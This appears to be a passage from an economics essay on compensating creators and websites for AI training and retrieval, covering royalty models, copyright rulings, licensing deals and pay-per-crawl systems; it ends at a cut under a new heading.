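A payment for new work also goes to people who would have produced it anyway. Suppose photographers used to upload 10,000 pictures a month to a website, and uploads fall to 8,000 after an AI company trains on them. A public fund then offers $1 for each new picture, which is just enough to bring back the missing 2,000. The fund spends $10,000 a month, of which $8,000 pays for pictures that photographers would have uploaded without the payment.

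The payments only move money to photographers, but if taxes waste 30 cents of each dollar raised, a $10,000 scheme wastes $3,000, or $1.50 for each of the 2,000 returning pictures. If the costs of making those pictures are spread evenly from nothing to $1, they add an average of 50 cents per picture. The scheme is worthwhile only if the returning pictures are worth more than $2 each on average to everyone who uses them, including AI developers.

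If only 500 pictures came back, the fund would spend $8,500 and waste $2,550, and each returning picture would have to be worth about $5.60 to justify it. The less people respond to payment, the harder the fund is to justify. If the photographers were still taking those 2,000 pictures and showing them elsewhere, as the Instagram evidence suggests, the fund would be paying mainly to put them back on the website.

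How people respond also depends on who receives the money. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume from the US Copyright Office, suggests that a record label may care mostly about money, while a musician may care more about keeping control of the music. Peukert notes that publishers and other intermediaries often take a large share of copyright income. If they keep the royalty, they could spend more on new work, but it would do little for an artist who stopped uploading because nobody had asked permission.

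## Who should pay for training data, and by what rule?

Taxpayers financed the fund in the photographers' example. Most proposals for training data would make AI developers pay instead. They differ over who sets the price, what the payment depends on and whether owners may refuse to let their data be used.

Payment can lead to new work only if creators expect it, so Fagan (2026) studies licensing by asking when a loss of content would harm AI models. Peukert suggests that a law could charge developers only for future works and leave claims about existing ones to the courts.

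Such a law would need a fixed starting date, because every new work soon becomes an existing one. If governments kept exempting existing works, hydrologists would learn to expect no payment. The law would have to keep requiring payment for works made after the date, even though each payment would come too late to affect the work it pays for.

### When nobody can negotiate

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that developers and copyright owners cannot negotiate because an AI model uses too many works. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, similarly told the British government that the cost of agreeing a licence with every owner would be prohibitive. Under Gans's assumption, developers cannot use the works if copyright applies in full, and can use them for free if there is no copyright. Gans finds that either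 rule can be better, depending on how much training harms the original creators and how much the AI model's quality depends on their work.

Suppose a developer could train on a news archive and on a collection of forum posts, and each would add $8 million of value for AI users. Training on the archive would lead newspapers to drop reporting worth $12 million to readers. Training on the posts would discourage people from writing posts worth $1 million.

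| Rule | Works used | Net value | Net value if the harm to news is $16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copyright | Neither | $0 | $0 |
| No copyright | Both | $3 million | −$1 million |
| Court decides each case correctly | Posts only | $7 million | $7 million |

Gans shows that a rule applied after the event, such as fair use, can be better than either general rule. Under American law, fair use lets people use a copyrighted work without permission if a court judges the use fair, partly by its effect on the market for the original.

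The advantage depends on courts measuring the harm well and developers predicting their rulings. Lawsuits are also expensive. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence in 2020 for training a legal search engine on its material. ROSS closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and an appeals court did not rule until September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Creators also receive nothing when a developer wins on fair use, so fair use cannot fund new work.

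### A model in which data goes out of date

Peukert's 2025 analysis for the European Parliament compares ways of funding new work. In his model, the most that any user would pay for AI is

A = σ^γ × S × μ^m

Here S is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The factor μ compares the flow of new works, N, with what the stock loses as it ages:

μ = N / (λS), but never more than 1

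λ is the share of the stock's value that disappears each month, and m determines how much a shortage of new works matters. Peukert sets λ at 1.5 percent, so a stock without new works loses half its value in just under four years. He sets m at one-half.

Suppose a stock of 1,000 works loses the equivalent of 15 works a month. If creators produce 15 new works a month, μ is 1 and AI keeps its value, and a sixteenth would add nothing. If they produce only 12, μ is 0.8 and A falls by about 11 percent, because the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89.

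Peukert compares four rules. An exception lets developers train on works without permission or payment. A statutory licence also lets them use works without permission, but they pay a fee that a public authority sets. Welfare here means the value that users, AI companies and creators get, minus the costs of producing new works and running the system.

| Rule | Works that developers may use | Payment to creators | Welfare per year |
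|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All except those whose owners object | None | $73.9 billion |

The exception does worse than the statutory licence because fewer new works appear under it. Peukert takes the figure for this fall, 21.4 percent, from the Unsplash study. A then falls by about 11 percent and welfare by about 21 percent, because a lower A reduces both the number of users and each user's gain.

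The opt-out does worst because developers also lose part of the stock. With γ at 2.88, withdrawing 2 percent of the works cuts A by almost 6 percent. Peukert chose a high γ because the works that owners withdraw differ from the rest, so some subjects lose much more than 2 percent. But the scaling laws imply that losing 2 percent of the data at random barely affects a model, so the opt-out's ranking depends heavily on the high γ.

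### Why the royalty is a share of revenue

The statutory licence in the model takes a percentage of AI companies' sales, as music and film licences often do. The payments grow with the market and need no public budget. Nobody has to measure each work's contribution to an AI model to set the total. Developers have no reason to leave works out, because adding one does not increase what they owe.

The cost of a royalty on AI sales falls mainly on people who use AI. A company that pays out part of each sale charges more, and some users leave. The royalty therefore moves the access charge from the training data to the finished product.

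In Peukert's main calculation, the loss from this charge is tiny. Running the licence costs $243 million, which he assumes is 10 percent of the royalties, roughly the average at 19 European organisations that collect royalties for creators. The royalties are therefore about $2.4 billion, while AI companies keep $2.3 billion. That makes the royalty about half of all sales, though he calls it modest.

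He assumes that competition keeps the price of AI near 1 percent of the most that anyone would pay, so if the price doubles, only about 1 percent of users leave. He bases this assumption on an experiment in which researchers asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up AI. The results implied that users gained about $97 billion a year, compared with $7 billion in industry revenue.

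### Why creators end up with almost nothing

Creators' net income is $32.2 billion a year in the licensing market but $3 million under the statutory licence. The authority sets the lowest royalty that restores the needed flow of new works, and creators spend nearly all of it producing those works. In the model, every new work costs about the same to make, so no creator can produce one for much less than the payment. If costs varied, as they did for the photographers, low-cost creators would keep some of the money.

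The $32.2 billion loss falls largely on users, who keep $54.9 billion of value in the licensing market and $96.7 billion under the statutory licence. Peukert faults licensing markets partly because they leave works out, but most of the loss in his calculation comes from price. Overhead of $3.8 billion implies royalties of about $38 billion, or roughly 97 percent of AI companies' sales.

No real market comes close to this. By September 2025 the deals Peukert could find were worth at least $300 million in total, while OpenAI alone claimed annual revenue of $12 billion. Real licensing may therefore cost users, and pay creators, much less than in the model.

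The model also assumes that the royalties pay only for works that would not otherwise exist. An authority usually cannot tell which those are. If it paid the same amount for every new work, creators would need about $10 billion a year instead of $2.2 billion. By Peukert's formulas, the royalty would rise to about 84 percent of sales and AI would cost six times as much as with no royalty. Most of the extra money would only move from users to creators, so total welfare would still be about $98 billion and the case for the licence would still hold.

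### What pushes the best royalty towards zero

A royalty is worthwhile only if it leads to new works that AI users need. The best rate falls towards zero if older data keeps its value, if creators barely respond to money, or if the collecting body spends most of the revenue on its own running costs.

The amount of value wasted also depends on how much AI companies compete. Raising $2.4 billion wastes about $44 million at the level of competition Peukert assumes. If the price of AI were already half the most that anyone would pay, raising the same sum would waste about $1.3 billion, as Dupuit's square rule implies, because the users who gave it up would each lose much more.

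The cost of new works is the least certain part of the calculation. Peukert uses an estimate for songs, $1.64 per unit in 2025 dollars. But his model measures the stock of works by its value to AI users, not by the number of works, so the $2.2 billion is a poor guide to what creators need. If new works cost ten times as much, restoring the flow of new works would take about 93 percent of AI sales. Welfare would then be about $75 billion, which is less than under the free exception. Peukert says readers should not treat the numbers as policy advice.

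Peukert advises authorities to err on the high side when they set the royalty. A royalty that is slightly too high does little harm, since few users leave, but if it is too low, AI loses value as its data ages.

His licence also takes away creators' right to refuse. He argues that owners who withdraw their works ignore the harm to users, who may get biased answers from an incomplete collection. But many artists on DeviantArt objected to AI using their work at all. If a compulsory licence led such people to publish less, it would reduce the flow of published work it is meant to restore.

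### When payment lets a platform take creators' customers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-made work, as Shutterstock and some other stock picture sites do. The AI is trained on the creators' work, and creators who leave take their training data with them.

Suppose a site has two photographers and 1,000 customers who each want one picture. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between the photographers' styles. The stronger photographer's picture is worth $8 to a customer whose taste it matches exactly, and the weaker one's is worth $6. Each value falls steadily as the match gets worse, by up to $10. The AI can match any taste, and its pictures are worth $7 to every customer if the site trains it on both photographers' work.

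The site sets one price for the photographers' pictures and another for the AI's. It pays photographers half the revenue from their own pictures. Staying on the site costs the weaker photographer $250 and the stronger one $333. The second column shows what happens if the site must also split half its AI revenue equally between the two photographers.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
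|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 300 | 50 |
| AI sales | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $250 | $1,663 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $750 | $1,850 |
| Site's income | $5,200 | $3,513 |
| Value customers keep | $500 | $13 |
| Total | $6,700 | $7,038 |

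If the site doesn't pay for training, it keeps all the money from AI pictures, so it would like customers to buy more of them. But if it charged more than $5 for photographers' pictures, the weaker photographer could no longer cover the $250 and would leave, which would make the AI worse. The site therefore protects that photographer's sales to keep the training data.

Payment for training removes that reason, because the weaker photographer now earns enough from the AI to stay without selling anything. The site therefore raises the price of photographers' pictures, and more customers choose the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before. Total value rises because more customers get pictures that match their taste, but the site charges them everything those pictures are worth.

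As the AI improves, the site that pays for training raises the price of photographers' pictures further, until AI serves every customer, while the site that does not pay keeps the price of their pictures unchanged. Luo and colleagues find that creators can still sell their work if it takes customers enough effort to get what they want from the AI. They also find that creators who contribute little may leave if payments depend on how much their work improves the AI.

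The result depends on the platform needing each creator's data. A site with two photographers will hold down a price to keep one of them, but a developer with millions of authors loses almost nothing when one leaves. The model therefore fits specialised picture sites better than chatbots trained on much of the web. It also leaves out how much new work creators choose to make, so it cannot show whether the extra income would lead to more pictures.

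### Could one organisation license everything?

A collective licence covers many owners' works in one agreement, and a collecting body divides the money. In the keynote *Generative AI*, the Berkeley law professor Samuelson (2025) discusses this as a possible compromise between copyright owners and AI companies, but has serious doubts about whether it would work.

In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens lists some of these doubts about the licence while complaining that Samuelson raises nearly every conceivable objection. The licence would have to be extremely broad because generative AI uses every kind of content. It is unclear whether a developer should pay for a work once or each time it trains on the work. The licence would also be difficult and expensive to administer.

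A royalty on revenue avoids the question of repeated training, since the developer owes the same percentage however often it reads a work. High running costs alone would not rule out such a royalty either. If the collecting body in Peukert's model spent half of what it collected, welfare would still be about $97 billion.

Dividing the money is harder, as Sag warned. A collecting body would need a rough rule, which may also pay the owners of old archives more than the people producing new work.

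Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue that existing collecting bodies are "uniquely equipped" to do the job while courts work out what the law requires. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, published their paper.

In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) propose a new legal right that would let owners control whether AI learns from their work. Copyright lets people learn from a book without permission, but Malone and Pasquale argue that this made sense only while human memory and speed limited learning. Owners would have to register their work to get the protection, so developers could keep using unregistered work for free.

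Brokers or a central clearing house would negotiate prices, and small developers would pay less than large ones. Auditors would check what developers had trained on but would not try to trace the sources of particular answers. Employees who reported unlicensed training would receive rewards.

Malone and Pasquale say this would not require the government to set prices. Their model is the American music society ASCAP, but when ASCAP and a broadcaster cannot agree on a fee, a federal court can set it under an old antitrust settlement. A clearing house that represented most authors would have similar power over prices and would probably need similar control. Without that control, users could end up paying the high prices of Peukert's licensing market.

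A central organisation could become less necessary if negotiation were cheaper. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that AI agents negotiate access and payment on behalf of creators and users, which would weaken Gans's assumption that negotiation is impossible. They warn that the agents could also collude and raise prices again, so they want public supervision.

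### Court rulings and settlements

American courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled largely for Anthropic and Meta on that question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that both decisions depended on the evidence in those cases. The US Copyright Office had concluded a month earlier that some training may be fair use and some may not.

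William Alsup, the judge in the copyright case against Anthropic, found that training on books was lawful but that the company had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected arguments that the sum was too small.

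The $3,000 compensates owners for piracy, not for the use of their books as training data. By Alsup's reasoning, a developer that obtained the same books lawfully would owe nothing for training on them. The settlement also offers little to writers of future books, because a company can avoid a similar payment by buying its copies.

The Third Circuit's decision in the Westlaw case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), was the first on AI training by an American appeals court. A contractor for ROSS had written about 25,000 practice questions and answers, using thousands of Westlaw's short summaries of legal points to frame the questions. The court held that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose.

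The Third Circuit called Thomson Reuters v. ROSS "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's software produced no new text and only returned passages from judges' opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect to test the reasoning in cases about generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the summaries at all. Under the merger principle, copyright does not cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

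A test based on direct competition fits Gans's argument, since a rival product is likely to do the most harm to the original. It would give little help to an author whose book is one of millions used to train a general chatbot.

### Proposals for new laws

In March 2026 the White House told Congress that training on copyrighted works is fair use and that courts should resolve the matter. It also suggested that Congress consider voluntary licensing. A bipartisan Senate bill would instead make developers liable for training on copyrighted works without the owners' explicit consent. Jurcys and Fenwick describe both proposals.

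European Union law already has an exception that allows copying works to analyse them unless their owners opt out, though people dispute how far it covers AI training. This exception is close to the rule that came last in Peukert's comparison. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to clarify the law and help owners form voluntary collective licences. Parliament also wanted courts to presume that developers who did not disclose their training data had infringed copyright, unless they could prove otherwise. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* says a statutory licence could come up when the Commission reviews EU copyright law.

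The British government had favoured an exception with an opt-out but backed away from it in March 2026 after an outcry. In December 2025 a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed something closer to Peukert's plan. Developers would get a compulsory licence for any work they could lawfully access and would pay royalties once they earned money from their models.

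### Deals for a lump sum

Meanwhile, copyright owners and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over several years.

A lump sum is a fixed cost for the developer, so it avoids the price rise that a revenue royalty causes. OpenAI can spread $250 million over hundreds of millions of users, but a small developer may be unable to pay. Lump sums can therefore reduce competition between AI companies, which would raise the price of AI.

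Deals go largely to owners who are worth negotiating with. News Corp can offer a large archive and credibly threaten to sue, while the hydrologist can do neither. The threat of a lawsuit also affects the price, so a fee may reflect the cost of litigation more than the value of the articles. If courts decide that training is fair use, owners with only old works to sell will find it harder to charge for them.

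The News Corp deal covers both old and new articles. Only the money for new articles can affect future reporting, and only if News Corp spends it on journalists.

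## Should AI systems pay for each page they fetch?

Lump-sum deals go to owners with a lot of content to sell. Small websites need a way to earn money from AI companies without negotiating with each one, and since July 2025 several companies have built payment systems for this. Most focus on retrieval, in which an AI system fetches web pages while it answers a question.

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot whether last week's flood affected the valley's wells. The model finished training months ago, so its parameters contain nothing about the flood. The system turns the question into one or more searches, picks some of the results, and fetches those pages or looks up copies it stored earlier. It then gives the model the question and the pages' text, and the model bases its answer on that text. According to PPC Land's *Google's new AI search guide challenges everything SEOs thought they knew*,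 Google's AI search features work this way and therefore still depend on websites.

Unlike training, retrieval produces a list of the pages the model received for an answer. A single page can also matter much more in retrieval than in training. If only the hydrologist has tested the wells since the flood, the system cannot answer the farmer without the hydrologist's page.

### What triggers a payment

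The internet company Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, so it can stop a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, before it reaches a website. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which each website sets one price for all its pages and decides which crawlers read free, pay or stay out. A purchase has four steps:

1. The crawler requests a page and signs the request digitally, so that other programs cannot pose as it.
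2. Cloudflare replies with the price and the message "402 Payment Required", part of the web's technical standards that sites had hardly ever used.
3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page and records a charge.

A crawler can also include its maximum price in its first request. Its operator still pays only the website's price, so the operator has no reason to understate the maximum. Cloudflare pays the websites monthly, according to its *Manage payouts*.

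A year later Cloudflare began moving away from counting crawls. In *Making AI search smarter*, a post on the company's blog, Conroy called crawling a crude measure of value because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes the newer system, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and Cloudflare handles the billing. One early partner, the search company Ceramic, pays when a page appears in its results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for people) buy single items as needed.

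Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets a seller charge any program for any request. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper explain in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that the buyer needs no account because it sends proof of payment with the request. Payments use stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The first users named in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) charge for AI processing, data connections and software tools, so the gateway is still weak evidence about selling articles. Amazon's cloud business added similar charging in June 2026, according to The Defiant.

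Microsoft runs a marketplace where publishers set licence terms and AI companies buy content to base answers on. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* promises publishers payment according to "delivered value", along with reports on how buyers used their content. Microsoft tested the idea in its Copilot assistant and then began adding other buyers, starting with Yahoo.

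Google has a pilot that pays websites when their content contributes significantly to AI answers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that publishers see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google's own account, *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* (Erickson), gives no payment rule either.

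| Arrangement | What triggers payment? | Who counts? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | Delivery of a page to a crawler | Cloudflare | The website |
| Pay Per Use | A use of the content, as the buyer defines it | The AI company | The AI company, if the website accepts |
| Monetization Gateway | A request that the seller has chosen to charge for | Cloudflare | The seller |
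| Microsoft's marketplace | Value delivered to the buyer | Microsoft | The publisher sets the terms |
| Google's pilot | A contribution that Google considers significant | Google | Google |
| Flat direct deal | The contract | Nobody needs to | Both sides negotiate |

What a payment scheme counts affects how people can cheat. Under Pay Per Crawl, an AI company cannot hide a fetch, but a website could split one article over ten pages and earn ten times as much. Pay Per Use removes that incentive but relies on reports from the company that owes the money, which the website has little way to check.

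Google's pilot covers about 100 publishers, as The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* first reported, and payments vary widely. Several small and midsize publishers received payments equal to about 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue, while one participant was on course for more than $1 million a year, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*. Publishers reported that subjects with keen readers and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. Payment by marginal contribution would produce the same pattern, since a page adds most when no other page can replace it.

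### What a crawler costs a website

The argument for free access assumes that serving one more reader costs almost nothing. This is less true of crawlers than of people. Websites keep copies of popular pages on servers close to readers, which makes each visit cheap. A crawler may fetch a whole site, including pages that nobody has opened for years, and the site's main servers have to handle the requests for those pages, which costs more.

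The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and video had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made up about 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots therefore generated roughly three and a half times as much of this expensive traffic as people did. Many of these bots were collecting training data, so the figures do not measure the cost of retrieval alone.

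According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*, Cloudflare and the university ETH Zurich similarly found in 2026 that more than 90 percent of the pages large crawlers processed were unique. Stored copies of popular pages therefore saved little work.

The cost of sending each page is still small. Suppose a website pays 10 cents for each gigabyte it sends. A 100-kilobyte page of text then costs a thousandth of a cent to send, and a 50-megabyte video costs half a cent.

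Under the access rule, a charge equal to this cost would be efficient. It would have to vary with how much data the website sends and how much computing its servers do. A single price for every request, as in Pay Per Crawl, must be too high for the page of text or too low for the video.

Much of the burden is also avoidable. Conroy estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. A notice that a page is unchanged would save both sides money. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said in November 2026 that OpenAI pays for such hints. A website that earns money from every crawl has less reason to send the notice.

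### A tenth of a cent per page

Suppose a website charges $0.001 per page, about 100 times the cost of sending text. An article that cost $500 to write needs 500,000 paid fetches to cover that cost. The $6,000 groundwater report needs 6 million. If each of its 100 potential readers asked a chatbot ten questions about it, and every question led to a paid fetch, the hydrologist would earn $1.

A higher price raises more money per page but leads AI systems to read less. Suppose the first page a system reads adds 10 cents to the value of an answer, the second adds 5 cents, and in general the k-th page adds 10/k cents. Processing each page costs the system 0.2 cents. It keeps reading as long as

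10/k ≥ 0.2 + p

where p is the charge per page in cents. With no charge, it reads 50 pages, and the answer is worth about 35 cents after processing costs. The table leaves out the tiny cost of sending the pages.

| Charge per page | Pages read per question | Websites receive | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| $0.001 | 33 | 3.3 cents | 0.7 cents |
| $0.005 | 14 | 7 cents | 5.3 cents |
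| $0.01 | 8 | 8 cents | 9.4 cents |

A fee of $0.001 per page wastes about 21 cents of value for each dollar that websites receive, and a fee of $0.01 wastes more than a dollar. The system skips the less valuable pages, such as a second source that would have confirmed the first or revealed a mistake in it.

Conroy expects AI agents to search dozens of times to answer a single question, so even tiny charges would add up. If an answer needs several particular pages, such as the only test results for each of five wells, their separate owners have the same reason to overcharge as in royalty stacking. If many pages would do equally well, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of sending a page, which leaves nothing to pay the writer. For example, if ten websites repeat a newspaper's scoop, the system can buy it from the cheapest.

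The system also faces the buyer's problem Arrow described, because it cannot judge what a page is worth before paying for it. A search result offers clues, and a system that remembers which websites were useful will guess better than most human readers.

If the terms let an AI company keep a copy, paying per crawl doesn't discourage further use, because the company pays for a page once and can then use it in any number of answers. Cloudflare's criticism of counting crawls overlooks this advantage. Payment per use matches rewards to value more closely, but it makes every answer that draws on the page more expensive.

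### The old case against micropayments

The idea of charging fractions of a cent for web pages dates from the 1990s. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in 1999 that the main obstacle was the effort of deciding whether each item was worth its price, which better payment technology could not remove. The writer Clay Shirky made a similar case in 2000. If a reader who values their time at $18 an hour takes five seconds to decide whether to open a $0.001 page, the decision uses 2.5 cents' worth of their time, 25 times the price of the page.

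Collecting the money was also expensive, and Lohe and colleagues write that below a certain price it cost more than the payment was worth. They argue that stablecoins have solved this, and that an agent can make thousands of tiny payments that a person could never approve one by one.

Software deals with Szabo's objection fairly well, because a person can give an agent a monthly budget and let it choose the pages. But the losses in the table come entirely from the price, since the system in that example already decides instantly and at no cost.

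The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argued in 2003 that people prefer flat rates even when they would pay less by the item, and that sellers often earn more from bundles. This is another reason to doubt per-page payment. AI agents may not share the dislike of paying by the item, but the people who fund them probably do. Bundles also average out a buyer's high and low values for different items, whether the buyer is a person or a program.

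Agents could also make it easier to charge different users different prices. Southern reports that websites may charge agents less if the agents explain why they are visiting. A student's agent might then pay less than a bank's, just as carts paid less than carriages to cross Dupuit's bridge. But unlike a bridge keeper, who could see which vehicle was crossing, a website has to rely on what the agent tells it.

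The charge also shuts out crawlers that cannot pay. Under Pay Per Crawl, a crawler without a Cloudflare billing account gets no pages from a website that charges, which Cloudflare calls equivalent to a block. The website neither gains nor loses revenue, but researchers, archives and small developers lose access. The Monetization Gateway reduces this problem by not requiring an account, though a crawler with no budget still gets no pages.

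### Readers who no longer arrive

Publishers reply that their pages were never really free. For nearly 30 years websites let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors, whom advertisers paid to reach. Cloudflare argued in 2025 that this exchange no longer makes sense for websites, because AI systems take their content and send them almost no visitors.

The evidence that visits are falling is fairly strong, though the size of the fall is uncertain:

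- The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary Google result in 8 percent of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent.
- Ahrefs, which makes marketing software, estimated from 300,000 search terms that AI summaries went with 34.5 percent fewer clicks on the top result. A later analysis put the figure at 58 percent.
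- Google's referrals to eight large British publishing groups fell by 7.1 percent in one quarter, as Abu-Fadel reports from a study by the Association of Online Publishers. At that rate, they would halve in a little over two years.

Google called Pew's method "flawed" and its set of searches "skewed", according to PPC Land, which reports the Pew and Ahrefs results. The objection is partly plausible, because Google may show summaries mainly for simple factual questions, which people often settled without clicking even before summaries existed. The fall at the British publishers does not have this problem, but other changes could have contributed to it.

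Cloudflare also publishes the number of pages each company's crawler fetches for every visitor it sends back. In July 2025 the figure was 38,000 for Anthropic and 1,091 for OpenAI. These ratios are weak evidence about retrieval, because nearly 80 percent of AI bots' crawling that year was for training. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it benefits when publishers find the numbers alarming.

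The money at stake per search is small. Suppose each visit earns a publisher 1 cent from advertising. On Pew's figures, 1,000 searches lead to about 150 visits without summaries and 90 with them, so websites lose 60 cents, or $0.0006 per search. If a summary draws on five pages, replacing the lost advertising would take about $0.00012 per page. If Google kept reading the same pages, a charge of $0.001 per page would bring in about eight times what the websites lost. This estimate leaves out revenue from visitors who would have subscribed.

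Payments appear to be far smaller than the losses. A publisher that gets 30 percent of its visits from Google loses about 2 percent of its total visits when Google's referrals fall by 7.1 percent. Smaller publishers reported payments from Google's pilot equal to 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue, a share about one-twentieth as large. The two figures come from different publishers, so the comparison is rough.

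Lost advertising revenue is separate from the cost of serving a page. When the farmer reads a chatbot's summary instead of visiting the newspaper's website, he saves time and the newspaper loses a cent of advertising revenue, but serving him uses no more resources than before. So the access rule still favours letting AI systems read existing pages at the cost of serving them. The newspaper's loss matters for the creation rule, because advertising paid for new articles without charging readers for existing ones.

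### Closing the gates

Websites that earn nothing from AI systems can block them. In July 2025 Cloudflare changed its default setting to block AI crawlers unless they pay. It also planned to block training bots by default on pages with advertising from 15 September 2026. The Next Web (2026) doubts that one company can repair the bargain between websites and crawlers, since Google's and Apple's crawlers may get past the block. It also reports that economists have begun to model a collapse of the open web.

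Websites were already restricting crawlers before these defaults. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, found in 2024 that websites had restricted about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, within a year. Among the dataset's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was about 28 percent. Most of these restrictions were requests that a crawler could ignore.

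A website with ordinary content gains little from blocking AI systems on its own, because they will use a similar page elsewhere. It also loses any visitors they would have sent. A newspaper with its own reporting has more power to withhold it. Blocking may therefore remove original work from AI answers first and leave the pages that repeat it.

People can usually still read a page that is closed to bots. But some websites may ask everyone to log in or subscribe because they can't reliably tell an agent from a person. Readers who don't would then lose access, even if they never used AI.

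The ability to refuse also affects what websites can earn. A publisher that had to leave Google's search results to stay out of its AI answers could hardly bargain over a price. Britain's competition regulator has required Google to separate these choices, and Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a test of a setting that lets websites stay out of AI search answers. The right to refuse helps websites much more when their content is hard to replace.

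### Flat fees for reading

A flat fee pays websites without discouraging an AI system from reading one more page. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example answers 10 million questions a year. At $0.001 per page, it reads 33 pages per question, websites receive $330,000, and about $70,000 of value is lost. If the chatbot's owner instead pays the websites a flat $330,000, the chatbot reads 50 pages per question and none of that value is lost.

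As with training deals, charging every buyer the same flat fee would shut out small buyers. A start-up whose chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year would pay $330 if charged by the page, but a flat fee of $330,000 would come to $33 per question, for answers worth about 35 cents each. A fee of 3.3 cents per question, however many pages the system reads, would suit both companies. But each question would still carry a charge, so people may ask fewer.

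A marketplace can reduce the negotiation needed for flat deals by covering many websites in one agreement, and Microsoft presents its own marketplace as a way to avoid separate deals between each pair of companies. The marketplace still has to divide the money among the websites. If it does so by use, the payments will have the faults of use counts, but the count would at least no longer affect how many pages an AI system reads.

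A flat fee on its own also gives AI companies no reason to limit the load their crawlers put on a website's servers. Coase's two-part charge fits this case well. An AI company could pay a flat amount towards the cost of writing, plus a charge for each fetch equal to what it costs the website. For a page of text, that charge would be about a thousandth of a cent.

Google has argued that deals for specialised content not on the public web are the most likely to last, according to Press Gazette. Google has an interest in paying as little as possible for public pages, but the economics partly support its argument. An owner of private data can withhold it, and no public page can replace it. Public pages that many websites could have published will probably earn little under any scheme that AI companies join voluntarily.

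## Should AI answers be priced per use?

Sending a page of text to an AI system costs a website about a thousandth of a cent. Generating an answer costs the AI company far more, because powerful chips must run for every question. The case against access charges is therefore weaker for chatbots than for the web pages they use.

An AI service has three parts with very different costs:

- **The trained model** is a file of parameters. It is expensive to produce, but anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing.
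- **Generating an answer** occupies chips that could be serving somebody else, so it is rival in the way that flour is.
- **The finished answer** is a piece of text that any number of people can reuse.

Zhang and Zhang (2026) write in *Beyond Private or Public* that language models can serve millions of people at near-zero marginal cost. The model file can be shared at that cost, but every answer takes computing. Their theory partly accounts for this by including a point at which a service becomes congested.

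### What a token price pays for

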